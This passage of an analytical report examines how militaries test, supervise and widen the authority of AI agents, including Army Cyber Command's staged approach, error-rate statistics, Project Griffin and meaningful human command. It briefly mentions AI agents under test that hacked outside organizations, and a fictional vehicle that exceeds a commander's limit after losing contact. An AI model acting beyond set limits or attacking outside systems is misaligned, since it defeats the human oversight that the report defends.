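The last assumption is that a human operator can stop unacceptable behaviour. To do so, the operator needs time, authority and an accurate idea of what the system is doing. Agents make all three harder to provide because they adapt as they work and may delegate tasks to other agents that the operator never sees.

In the vignette on supervision, an agent continuously proposes tasks for units. The number of proposals an officer must check depends on how fast the agent produces them, not on how many officers are on duty. An officer therefore has the least time for review during heavy fighting, when conditions change constantly and are most confusing.

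Approval rates do not show whether the officer is coping, because they rise both when an agent improves and when approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. This would help, but a headquarters also needs an independent estimate of how many proposals were bad.

Earlier research on automation found that more automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload. It also makes people slower to recover when the automation fails, because they have been watching instead of doing the work. A headquarters could therefore run more smoothly with agents for months and still handle its first serious failure worse than it would have before.

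Richard and colleagues identify this problem but do not assess how to solve it, because that would require experiments with people and a stable baseline for the agent's behaviour. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, since human judgement is central to the Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network. They write that until there are criteria for adequate awareness, time and workload, the commitment to human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator".

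### What testers can still support

Richard and colleagues do not conclude that agents are untestable. They think the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for use in a headquarters", but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. Four of these are especially useful:

- **The agent is suitable for a stated role under stated conditions.** Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a vehicle. War is harder to specify because an enemy will try to push the agent outside those conditions.
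- **Testers can recognize a bad sequence of steps even if the final answer looks good.** This requires records of sources, tools and intermediate results.
- **Software blocks certain actions before they happen.** A rule could prevent the agent from moving a protecting unit within two hours of an attack unless a commander agrees.
- **The agent's behaviour varies only within known limits.** Testers establish this by running the same task many times from the same starting state.

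Rules that software can enforce seem the most promising for human approval, because they require approval at points that people chose in advance. They would have caught the dangerous reassignment in the vignette. They work less well for goals such as "protect the population", which nobody can translate completely into a rule.

Measuring variation takes many runs. If an agent avoids a particular error in all of 50 independent runs, its true rate of that error could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without an error. The result applies only to that task and starting state, so a headquarters with 40 important tasks would need about 12,000 runs, and more once the agent's memory had changed.

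Some evidence can therefore come only from actual use. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, giving it a sample of the live information the working agent receives, and comparing their answers. A growing difference would trigger new tests even if nobody had changed the software. Commanders could also introduce an agent in stages, as Army Cyber Command is already doing, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters.

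To address any remaining uncertainty, Richard and colleagues want test evidence to have a named owner and an expiry date, so that permission to use an agent would lapse unless someone renewed it. The Pentagon's promise to keep testing Agent Network after fielding would fit such a system, but the announcement does not specify how long a test result stays valid or who must withdraw an agent when the result expires.

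## Army Cyber Command: widening an agent's authority by stages

U.S. Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks computer networks for the Army, gives AI agents authority in stages. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build agents and train them for jobs that its people already do. Each agent starts with narrow permissions, and the command plans to widen them if the agent performs well. Officers come to trust new subordinates in much the same way. But an agent can take thousands of actions a day, so it may still make many mistakes even after a long record without errors.

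### From the sandbox to the live network

According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026), the task force's about eight to ten members took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows. The agents' roles include data engineer, host analyst (examining individual computers for signs of intrusion) and red team member (attacking the Army's own defences to test them). The command also has 17 "agentic mission elements" working on the Pentagon's network.

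Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described most of the process in August, as reported in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). In October, he added details about the sandbox and the governance board.

1. The agent receives one work role and a job qualification record, as a human operator would.
2. It trains to the human standard and practises in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the live network.
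3. It goes on a mission while a human watches.
4. Humans check the results. If the agent has made a mistake, they teach it the right way and retrain it.
5. A governance board decides whether it may continue the task without a human in the loop.

Eubank said on 12 October that "all work right now" had a human in the loop. It is unclear what this means for a single action. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that every machine team checks in with the human team daily. If an agent changes a setting in the morning and a human looks at it in the afternoon, the human only reviews the change after it is made. The Vanguard USA, summarizing other reports, describes a stricter routine in which operators check an agent's work before it moves to the next task. That would limit a mistake to one task, though a task may include many actions.

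Checking also takes time. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or roughly 125 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, one person would need more than 12 days to review the agent's two days of output. To keep up, the command would need about six full-time reviewers or would have to check only a sample.

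### What a commander knows about a lieutenant

A commander may give a new lieutenant some independence after a few exercises and some months of working together. Commanders rarely watch a lieutenant perform 3,000 tasks first, because they have other evidence. The lieutenant has passed the same courses as hundreds of earlier officers, whose typical mistakes are well known. A lieutenant who handles one difficult situation sensibly will probably do the same in a similar one, and most ask for help when an order makes no sense.

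Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, who made a similar point to The Intercept. He said that the military trusts 19-year-old Marine corporals with live ammunition partly because they know enough about the world to think, "Yeah, I probably shouldn't do that," and that current public AI lacks this knowledge.

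An agent's abilities can also be much more uneven than an officer's. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* cites test results from METR, an independent evaluator, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved a 30-hour robotics task in six out of six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The essay still favours treating agents as subordinates, with commanders qualifying them task by task and humans owning the risk. Its author applies mission command at home to a group of agents that looks for underpriced computer hardware, a task in which mistakes matter much less than in defending a military network.

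An agent has some advantages over a human trainee. It can repeat an exercise thousands of times, and its trainers can replay a failure exactly. If the command copies a qualified agent, the copies start with the same abilities and the same faults, so an attacker who finds a way to fool one could fool them all.

Eubank said in August that the command had not let any agents "assume risk on their own behalf". Strictly speaking, no agent can do that, because the commander remains responsible even when the board lets an agent work unsupervised.

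### How much a clean record proves

Eubank said in October that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many of their actions humans checked, which he did not say.

If an agent has the same probability *p* of making an error on every action, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that it completes *n* actions without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The result is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean actions, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

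The table applies the rule to an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day. The last column assumes that a human needs one minute to check each action.

| Clean actions checked | Error rate is below | Errors a day could be as high as | Time needed for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 5,000 hours |

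These are upper limits, and the agent's actual error rate may be far lower. But a board that wants to rule out more than one error a day needs 30,000 actions without an error. The agent can take that many in three days, while one person would need about three months of full-time work to check them. Checking a random sample is faster, but then *n* is the number of actions in the sample, even if the agent took a million.

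One error in 3,000 actions raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. Errors that the checkers miss matter more. If they notice only half of the agent's mistakes, the limit doubles, and even 3,000 actions with no detected errors would be consistent with as many as 20 errors a day. The experiments on machine advice suggest that people often miss such mistakes, so the command could plant known errors in the agents' work and count how many its checkers find.

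The more agents take the same test, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 actions without a mistake. If 17 such agents take the test, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one passes.

### Why retraining restarts the count

The rule of three applies only if the agent being promoted is the one that built up the record. Task Force Lexington retrains agents after mistakes, which makes this condition hard to meet. Retraining should improve an agent, but it can also change behaviour that was already correct. Strictly, the count should return to zero after each retraining. A more practical rule would be to rerun the old tests automatically and have humans check a new sample before restoring the agent's permissions. Even without retraining, test evidence goes out of date if an agent's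 memory grows or its tools change.

The command might find it easier than other users to keep an agent unchanged. DefenseScoop reports that the command has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models because of their cost and a lack of AI governance. If it controls its own models, no supplier can suddenly replace one.

The rule also assumes that future tasks resemble those in the record. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 actions without error, 2,970 of them sorting routine alerts and 30 disconnecting computers that seemed infected. The record supports an error rate below about 0.1 per cent for sorting alerts, but only below about 10 per cent for disconnecting computers. Promoting the agent for "network defence" based on all 3,000 actions would hide this difference, so the board is right to decide by task.

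Even the same task can be harder on a different network. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Army's cyber institute at West Point, reviews research on agents that learn network defence by trial and error in simulations. These agents are good at fast choices such as adjusting firewall rules, but struggle with unfamiliar network configurations. The paper describes a "control deficit", a growing gap between what agents can do and people's ability to use them responsibly.

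The assumption is even weaker when there is an enemy. Errors in a sandbox may occur at random, but an attacker who discovers that an agent ignores a certain kind of traffic will send that kind, and an error that occurred once in 10,000 actions could then occur every time.

### Project Griffin: acting within set limits

The Army is about to test how much an agent may do by itself on a live network. The pilot, Project Griffin, is for an AI system that responds to attacks on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to develop the system for a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

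The Army already uses an AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, which detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser. That figure does not measure how often the platform raises false alarms, which matter more once software acts on them. With Project Griffin, the system could also respond to suspicious activity that meets specified thresholds by isolating a computer or blocking traffic without waiting for a person, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*.

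DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) lists several safeguards in the requirements. Administrators must be able to adjust the confidence threshold for each level of response. They also get a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds, an "undo" function and a complete record of every action. The system therefore combines approval within limits, a veto and review afterwards.

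The undo function is especially useful for widening authority by stages. If the system wrongly blocks a connection for five minutes, a human can restore it, and the command learns from the mistake with little harm done. The board could reasonably allow such actions after a few hundred error-free trials but require many thousands before letting an agent disconnect a server that carries orders to troops. A human could restore the server, but the orders would still arrive late.

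Pugh describes the planned response as autonomous "within prescribed parameters of a human operator, or even in conjunction with that". The Army has not decided which actions to allow. According to Eubank, the remaining question is "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

### An offensive agent with minimal oversight

Army Cyber Command is also involved in a project that seems to depart from this staged approach. In July 2026 a public notice asked companies for proposals for an agent that could move through computer networks by itself and neutralize targets. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that documents obtained by The Intercept show the agent is mainly for offensive missions. According to the project's web page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Evaluators had narrowed 65 proposals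 to five by October. No working tool is publicly known, and the command did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage.

Eubank's assurance may still be true, because he was describing current work and the solicitation concerns a future tool. "Minimal" oversight could also include operators setting in advance what the agent may attack. But Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of U.S. Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across the armed services, had said more broadly in April that "we would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). An agent that works with little or no contact after launch would be hard to reconcile with that statement, unless setting its limits beforehand counts as being in the loop.

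The bigger difficulty is that humans need to watch the agent work before they widen its authority at each stage. Inside an adversary's network, they may see little of what it does, and they cannot check its work every day or retrain it between tasks. They could supervise thousands of its actions on practice networks, but the real target may differ from those networks in ways nobody knows beforehand.

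Mistakes could also affect people who have nothing to do with the conflict. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked what path such an agent would take to its target, and whether it might disable an American water utility that the adversary was using as a staging point. Novotny said existing military rules already cover this type of concern. He said his staff know about hospitals and schools before an operation and test whether the model follows their instructions. That may work for sites on a list, but the list is unlikely to include a utility that an adversary has secretly broken into.

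### Should fear slow adoption?

Pugh said in October that the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". He argued that bad actors will use AI regardless of Army policy, so the Army's defenders need the same advantage. Eubank argued for using AI on grounds of speed after a wargame in April with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, an adversary's AI launched repeated waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. In Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, he calls it "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster.

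Dotterrer and colleagues provide some support for this. A single person can deploy automated attacks with little infrastructure, whereas automated defence takes a lot of integration, testing and coordination. An army that waits for perfect agents could lose its network in the meantime.

Critics reply that urgency is a reason to build controls first. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* discusses private companies that may soon conduct cyber operations for the US government, but its advice would suit the Army too. It recommends realistic tests on simulated networks, certification by senior officials, live monitoring, tamper-proof logs, a way to shut agents down and a narrow set of targets. It cites the summer's incidents, in which AI agents under test hacked outside organizations, as evidence for caution. An Army official called one of these incidents, the attack on Hugging Face, a "reality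 check", but saw it mainly as a sign of what deliberate attackers could do.

Eubank and Just Security both accept that limits can loosen over time, but Eubank wants to reduce the guardrails as agents perform well, while Just Security would adjust them as methods for controlling agents improve. Waiting for better control methods is safer because an agent's good record does not show whether anyone could stop it if it failed. But waiting could leave useful defensive agents idle for years. For reversible actions on the Army's own network, good performance and a tested undo function are probably enough. They are not enough for attacks on other people's networks, where an undo function may not exist.

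After the wargame, Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", and Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk from agents during a conflict than in peacetime. His suggestion is understandable, since delay does more harm during an attack, but it would widen the agents' authority just when their tasks changed most and their peacetime records were least relevant. The Army could reduce that problem by testing agents against wartime attacks and deciding which extra permissions they would receive before a conflict begins.

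## A proposal to command machines instead of controlling them

Army Cyber Command trains its agents for human jobs and checks their work before widening their authority. Hepworth and three colleagues, all based in Australia, want to make a similar relationship the general rule, which they call "meaningful human command". A commander would give a machine a purpose and limits, as with a human subordinate, and the machine would decide how to carry out the task. They propose this as a successor to meaningful human control, which 42 states endorsed in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The idea looks workable for tasks such as moving supplies or casualties, where a commander can express most of the limits as numbers, but it is less convincing when the machine has to work out what the commander left unsaid.

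### The complaint against control

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator oversees a system directly and can intervene. They list four requirements, taken from earlier reviews, that most versions of the concept share. Operators need training and clear information. They also need the means and time to intervene. The system must be predictable and thoroughly tested. Someone must be accountable for it from design to retirement.

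They object that close supervision defeats the purpose of buying autonomous machines. It gives up much of the machines' speed and needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Armed forces also assign responsibility through the chain of command, not to whoever operates the controls.

This is a fair criticism of constant supervision, but only one of the four requirements, timely intervention, depends on a live link. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that control does not have to mean steering a machine remotely, so some campaigners could accept much of their proposal while still calling it control.

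The new name draws on the distinction between command and control, which Australian doctrine also makes. Hepworth and colleagues propose "human command, AI-supported control". The human decides why a mission is necessary, what it must achieve and how much risk is acceptable. The machine works out the rest and may pass parts of the task to other machines.

Devitt's 2023 paper, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human command", proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state beforehand how doctors should treat them. These directives are closer to a list of instructions than the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues, which relies on the commander's intent to cover unforeseen situations.

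### A wounded soldier and a blocked track

They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. The notes in italics mark who decides at each step.

1. An enemy munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Air defences make a helicopter too risky, and a normal evacuation would take more troops out of the fight. The commander decides to send the soldier to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. *Human decision.*
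2. The commander explains the purpose and priorities in ordinary speech. The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. *Delegated: drafting the options.*
3. The commander picks the covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If it leaves the planned route and adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation. *Human decision on the route and limits. Delegated: all driving within them.*
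4. The trail is unusually dry and the vehicle raises a lot of dust. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and reports this. *Delegated.*
5. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message asking for guidance. *Not delegated.*
6. The message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. *Decided by the machine, which relies on the commander's intent.*
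7. Partway through the detour, the commander receives the notice and approves. *Human approval after the fact.*
8. The vehicle delivers the soldier to a field hospital.

On a one-hour journey, 5 per cent is three minutes and 7 per cent is just over four. The vehicle's choice was sensible, because a human driver who waited beside the tree for permission while the casualty got worse would deserve criticism. Hepworth and colleagues regard the choice as the kind of mission command one would expect between two humans.

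But the commander had set a limit, and losing contact released the machine from it. An enemy could therefore remove the limit by jamming communications. The US directive requires nearly the opposite of weapons, which must break off or get more input if they cannot finish within the intended limits. The commander could have avoided this problem by adding, "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10 per cent." That sentence would have delegated the decision to detour in advance, and nobody would have had to wonder whether the vehicle understood the intent.

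The limits have smaller gaps too. It is unclear whether the 7 per cent includes the earlier slowdown. If it doesn't, the total delay is 9 or 10 per cent, and a commander who judged each message separately might not notice the total. The vehicle also measures its own exposure, so if its sensors miss a drone overhead, it will report that it is well hidden and the limit will not take effect.

A platoon leader would rarely ask a human driver to report a three-minute delay. Despite its name, the arrangement is mostly approval within fairly tight limits. That suits an unarmed vehicle, whose worst likely mistake is to arrive late or get lost with one casualty on board. Hepworth and colleagues think their framework extends to all military AI, but the evacuation example doesn't show how it would work for a machine that decides whom to shoot.

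### Which principles a machine can meet

In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Bunker considered which principles of mission command a machine can meet. Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise that assessment.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Mixed | Yes, in the sense of "functional confidence" |
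| Commander's intent | Mixed | Yes |
| Mission orders | Mixed | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Mixed | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

All four mixed answers become "yes". Some of this is plausible, since current language models can turn a spoken order into a list of goals and constraints. But the vehicle is fictional, and it understands the commander's intent because its inventors wrote the story that way. They admit elsewhere in the paper that nobody has defined, formalized or measured a machine's understanding. A more cautious scorer would have left shared understanding at "mixed".

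Hepworth and colleagues also give a generous answer on risk, arguing that machines are good at calculating risks and choosing accordingly. But in the Army's doctrine, accepting a risk also means answering for the outcome. In the story, the vehicle estimated the risks of each route and the commander accepted them.

### Building human choices into the software

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that the usual final approval of a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Requiring approval for every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that apply to every decision it makes.

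In the proposal's mathematical form, *A*(*f*) describes an agent's behaviour by how often its parts change. Intent and policy limits change slowly, so they have a low frequency *f*, while reactions to local events have a high one. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), sets how much of each part to keep. Applying *W*(*f*) to *A*(*f*) gives *S*(*f*), the resulting behaviour. If this means multiplying the two, a weight of 1 at low frequencies preserves the mission's purpose, and a weight of 0.2 at high frequencies keeps a fifth of the agent's improvisation.

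This is more of an analogy than a design, because the article does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision. The speed of a change is also a poor guide to whether software should suppress it. Calling off a strike because an ambulance has arrived is a fast reaction to a local event, so a filter that damps such reactions would damp this one too. Annett and Giordano want the weights to vary with the context, but then someone has to anticipate cases like the ambulance.

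*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published a month earlier, is more practical. It combines the same idea with mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, transparent outputs and decision logs. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, AI gathers data and makes recommendations while a human decides. At the highest, people influence the outcome only through doctrine, institutional controls and tests before the system is used. Commanders would choose the level according to the mission and its risk.

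The two versions are compatible if built-in rules handle the routine decisions and the checkpoints are rare. Commanders can also set the level of autonomy separately for each function. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) points out that autonomy in particular functions does not make a whole system autonomous. For example, the evacuation vehicle could steer itself but still need permission to abandon its passenger.

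Annett and Giordano also worry about systems that judge success by their own outputs. According to INSS's *Losing the Loop*, the first part of their series, commanders may then act on results that look coherent inside the model but do not match events outside it. Building in the right intent would not prevent this. A vehicle with perfect instructions about concealment could still misjudge whether anyone can see it, and would need an outside observer to correct it.

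### Nichols: commanders who own every risk

Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, is more willing to treat agents as a force. In an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, he argues that commanders should give agents missions and intent, and should own every authority and risk. Human subordinates share this responsibility, but an agent cannot, because it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander is therefore also responsible for tasks that agents, rather than humans, write and assign to other agents.

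In return, Nichols wants commanders to have control over the model itself. A unit that rents a model on a supplier's servers depends on a link that an enemy can cut, and on a company or government that can withdraw the service. He cites this year's order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. He prefers smaller models that units can run, inspect and retrain themselves.

He proposes a modest one-year trial in which half a dozen officers would each lead a unit of agents, with ten humans including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. Each unit would record its model versions, orders, agent taskings and human interventions. The Army's guidance of 1 October, by contrast, calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous fires (weapons such as artillery) by fiscal year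 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

One of Nichols's suggestions weakens the comparison between models and subordinates. Suppliers train models to refuse some requests, and he would let engineers remove these refusals, retrain the model on the law of war and have officials certify the result. Some refusals interfere with lawful military work. But soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and that duty restrains their superiors. Certifiers would need to check that the modified model still refuses such orders and obeys the others.

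*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, takes a more conservative view. It calls the commercial model of agents as "primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command. It argues that human commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down, while fast systems on both sides may escalate faster than anyone can follow. Nichols's units would have humans in charge, but with ten people and agents doing everything else, it is doubtful that anyone would slow things down often.

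### Can a machine grasp intent?

A good subordinate wants the mission to succeed for much the same reasons as the commander. The soldiers in the evacuation story watch a friend leave on the vehicle, and any of them would have fought to keep that friend alive, but the vehicle has only a goal and no attachment to the person it carries. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* adds that AI reasons differently from people, so a commander who knows how a lieutenant would react still knows little about how a machine will.

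The best reply is that shared purpose is valuable mainly because it makes people predictable in situations their orders didn't cover. If a commander can predict the machine in some other way, its lack of feelings matters less. Writing in War on the Rocks in 2025, Benjamin Jensen and Major General Jake Kwon argued that a soldier could express intent to a swarm of drones as long as the soldier and the algorithm shared a set of reference points. Soldiers get these from map exercises, wargames and visits to old battlefields. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record how people decide in such exercises, so that machines can learn from the same cases.

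This could teach a machine a good deal about tactics, but less of the knowledge so ordinary that nobody mentions it in an exercise. Suppose the wounded soldier dies ten minutes into the journey. A human driver would realize that speed no longer mattered and might turn back to keep the vehicle safe. The order to save a life, stay hidden and avoid delay doesn't cover this. A current language model would probably give the right answer if asked. It is less certain that it would raise the matter unprompted, in the middle of the task and without contact.

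The vehicle in the story repeats its route and limits before it leaves, which mostly shows that it received them. The commander would learn more by asking what it would do if the soldier died, if it found a second casualty, or if the only open road ran through a village. Sensible answers wouldn't guarantee sensible behaviour, but a bad answer would alert the commander to a problem before the vehicle left.

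Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks machines cannot close this gap in close combat. Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and social cues to tell the difference. No statement of intent could list all those cues, and an officer would not think of trying.

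Ramos's own experience supports the argument less well than he suggests. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

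The Rangers in the platoon shared the same purpose, training and danger, and none of them needed an order not to shoot fellow Rangers. They still did so because all their sources supported the same wrong conclusion. This was a failure of information, like the matching Patriot reports in 2003. Ramos acknowledges that software that compared the sources and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants such software to inform the human's decision, not replace it.

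People also misread the kind of scene in which Ramos trusts their judgement. CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who perceives accurately and reasons rationally. That is a good reason to compare machines with real soldiers, but it doesn't show that a machine would have recognized the girls.

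### Who takes the blame

Hepworth and colleagues argue that people remain responsible when autonomous machines are used, because a chain of human decisions always leads to that use. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. The strike on the school in Minab fits this argument. Outsiders cannot tell who approved it because the Pentagon has not published its investigation, a choice the software didn't force.

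Nichols's rule would at least settle who is responsible. But making commanders own a risk is fair, and likely to make them careful, only if they can do something about it. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that commanders will not be able to field a system with confidence unless they can limit what it may do and against which targets. A commander whose model changed overnight without notice could be punished for an error that care could not have prevented. Other commanders might then avoid agents altogether or stop reporting mistakes.

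The arrangement could also harm the person in command. Ramos told his commander straight away that the order to fire was his decision and his responsibility. He had made that decision himself and knew what he had relied on, but someone responsible for every act of 50 agents might have to answer for deaths without having decided anything at the time. *Conscientious Centaurs* examines how people who become "enmeshed" with autonomous weapons may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong.

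### Trust without shared training

Hepworth and colleagues concede that only one principle of mission command, mutual trust, does not fully apply to machines. They think one-way trust, from human to machine, can be enough within set limits if the machine is reliable and humans keep overseeing it. Armies already rely on animals in roughly this way. Nichols notes that the US Army calls its mine-detector dogs specialized tools but still gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

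One-way trust works best when people can count successes. After 500 evacuations, a unit would know how often the vehicle arrived on time. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that such records help least when the output is a plan or a forecast. The best available plan may still fail, and a plan based on a chance correlation may succeed. Commanders could therefore use an agent to draft campaign plans for years without gaining a clear basis for trusting it.

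In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of drones that fly alongside fighter jets describes the related problem of unexpected behaviour. Crews look for a malfunction when an ordinary aircraft does something strange, but an autonomous aircraft's surprise may be a good idea. An unplanned turn could distract an enemy and save the pilot's life, or it could cause a collision. The test pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual that rates tasks by how hard they are for the agent and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. This is sensible, although a probability in a manual is of little use to an operator who has two seconds to judge the turn.

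Soldiers may also trust a machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar signals. The platoon could mistake this for loyalty, treat the vehicle like a working dog, and be surprised when it followed a different signal under fire. Hepworth and colleagues also propose giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what they are qualified to do. They insist that this is not meant to make robots seem human, but it could easily have that effect. A list of approved tasks would convey the same information with less risk of confusion.

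### Does AI centralize command?

Mission command among humans could suffer even if the machines behaved perfectly. Serving officers have warned that live data tempts senior leaders to interfere, and AI removes one of the main obstacles, which is lack of time. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* compares a commander to a conductor who sets the tempo and relies on the musicians to play the notes. Unlike a conductor, who hears the whole orchestra, a general has never been able to follow every unit at once. A general who spent two minutes on each of 100 platoons would need more than three hours. Software can watch all 100 at once and raise an alert whenever one departs from the plan. Moltke argued that a meddling commander soon runs out of time, and that limit would then protect junior officers much less.

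Built-in intent could have a similar effect without anyone watching. If a headquarters sets the weights for every machine in the army, a captain will command machines whose preferences someone else chose. The captain can give them orders, but may not know that they will sacrifice speed for concealment, or how much. Annett and Giordano's proposal would need to let local commanders see and change at least some of the weights. Nichols thinks large models that run in distant data centres pose a comparable danger because they push the Pentagon towards centralization.

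Others expect AI to strengthen mission command. *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), from the US think tank SCSP, suggests that AI could help balance central direction with local freedom. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that clearer information reinforces the intent of mission command. One good argument for this view is that a captain with an AI agent could compare routes or plan supplies without waiting for a larger headquarters. But the same agent can also report the captain's every choice to superiors. These are all predictions, and none is supported by a comparison of units with and without such tools.

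A small difference in how mission command is defined affects how much freedom subordinates have. Nichols, like Jensen and Kwon, summarizes it as centralized planning and decentralized execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticizes this formula for blurring NATO's definition, which centralizes the intent, not the plan. It warns that the concept is rather empty if subordinates are left only with execution. AI makes this narrow version easier to practice, since a headquarters with fast planning agents could send every company a detailed plan and update it hourly. The vehicle in the evacuation story, which drafted its own routes, would then have a larger role in planning than the captain.

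The damage from deferring to AI might take years to appear. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders learn through practice to take in a whole situation quickly, an ability the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, and that deferring to AI erodes it. They also fear that officers who all use the same models will lose the variety of views that lets somebody notice what a model has missed.

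Jamming has the opposite effect, because a general whose data feed fails has to rely on junior officers again. Those officers will cope better if they are used to deciding for themselves. An army could test whether they are by switching off the feed for a few days during an exercise, without warning the general or the junior officers.

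## An approval procedure that keeps the context

An approver can catch a mistake only if the information in front of them reveals it, and an outdated label like the one at Minab doesn't show that it is outdated. Armies have a milder version of this problem with human subordinates, and they deal with it by having subordinates repeat the mission back, rehearsing the plan, and listing the facts that the staff must report. The same routines can work for AI agents, but an agent has to write down much of what a human officer would mention in conversation.

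### Backbriefs, rehearsals and critical facts

In a backbrief, subordinates tell the commander in their own words what they must do and why. Teaching material from Marine Corps University describes a similar meeting, the confirmation brief, which lets a senior commander find gaps in the plan and places where subordinates' plans do not match it.

*Types of Rehearsals*, an older US Army training text, warns that backbriefs, in which people only talk about the plan, expose fewer problems than rehearsals in which they physically act it out. It criticises the 38 per cent of task forces at the Army's combat training centres that used only backbriefs. But a rehearsal cannot replace the backbrief. Fires Bulletin (2018), an Army artillery journal, calls it a waste of time to rehearse a plan that the participants poorly understand.

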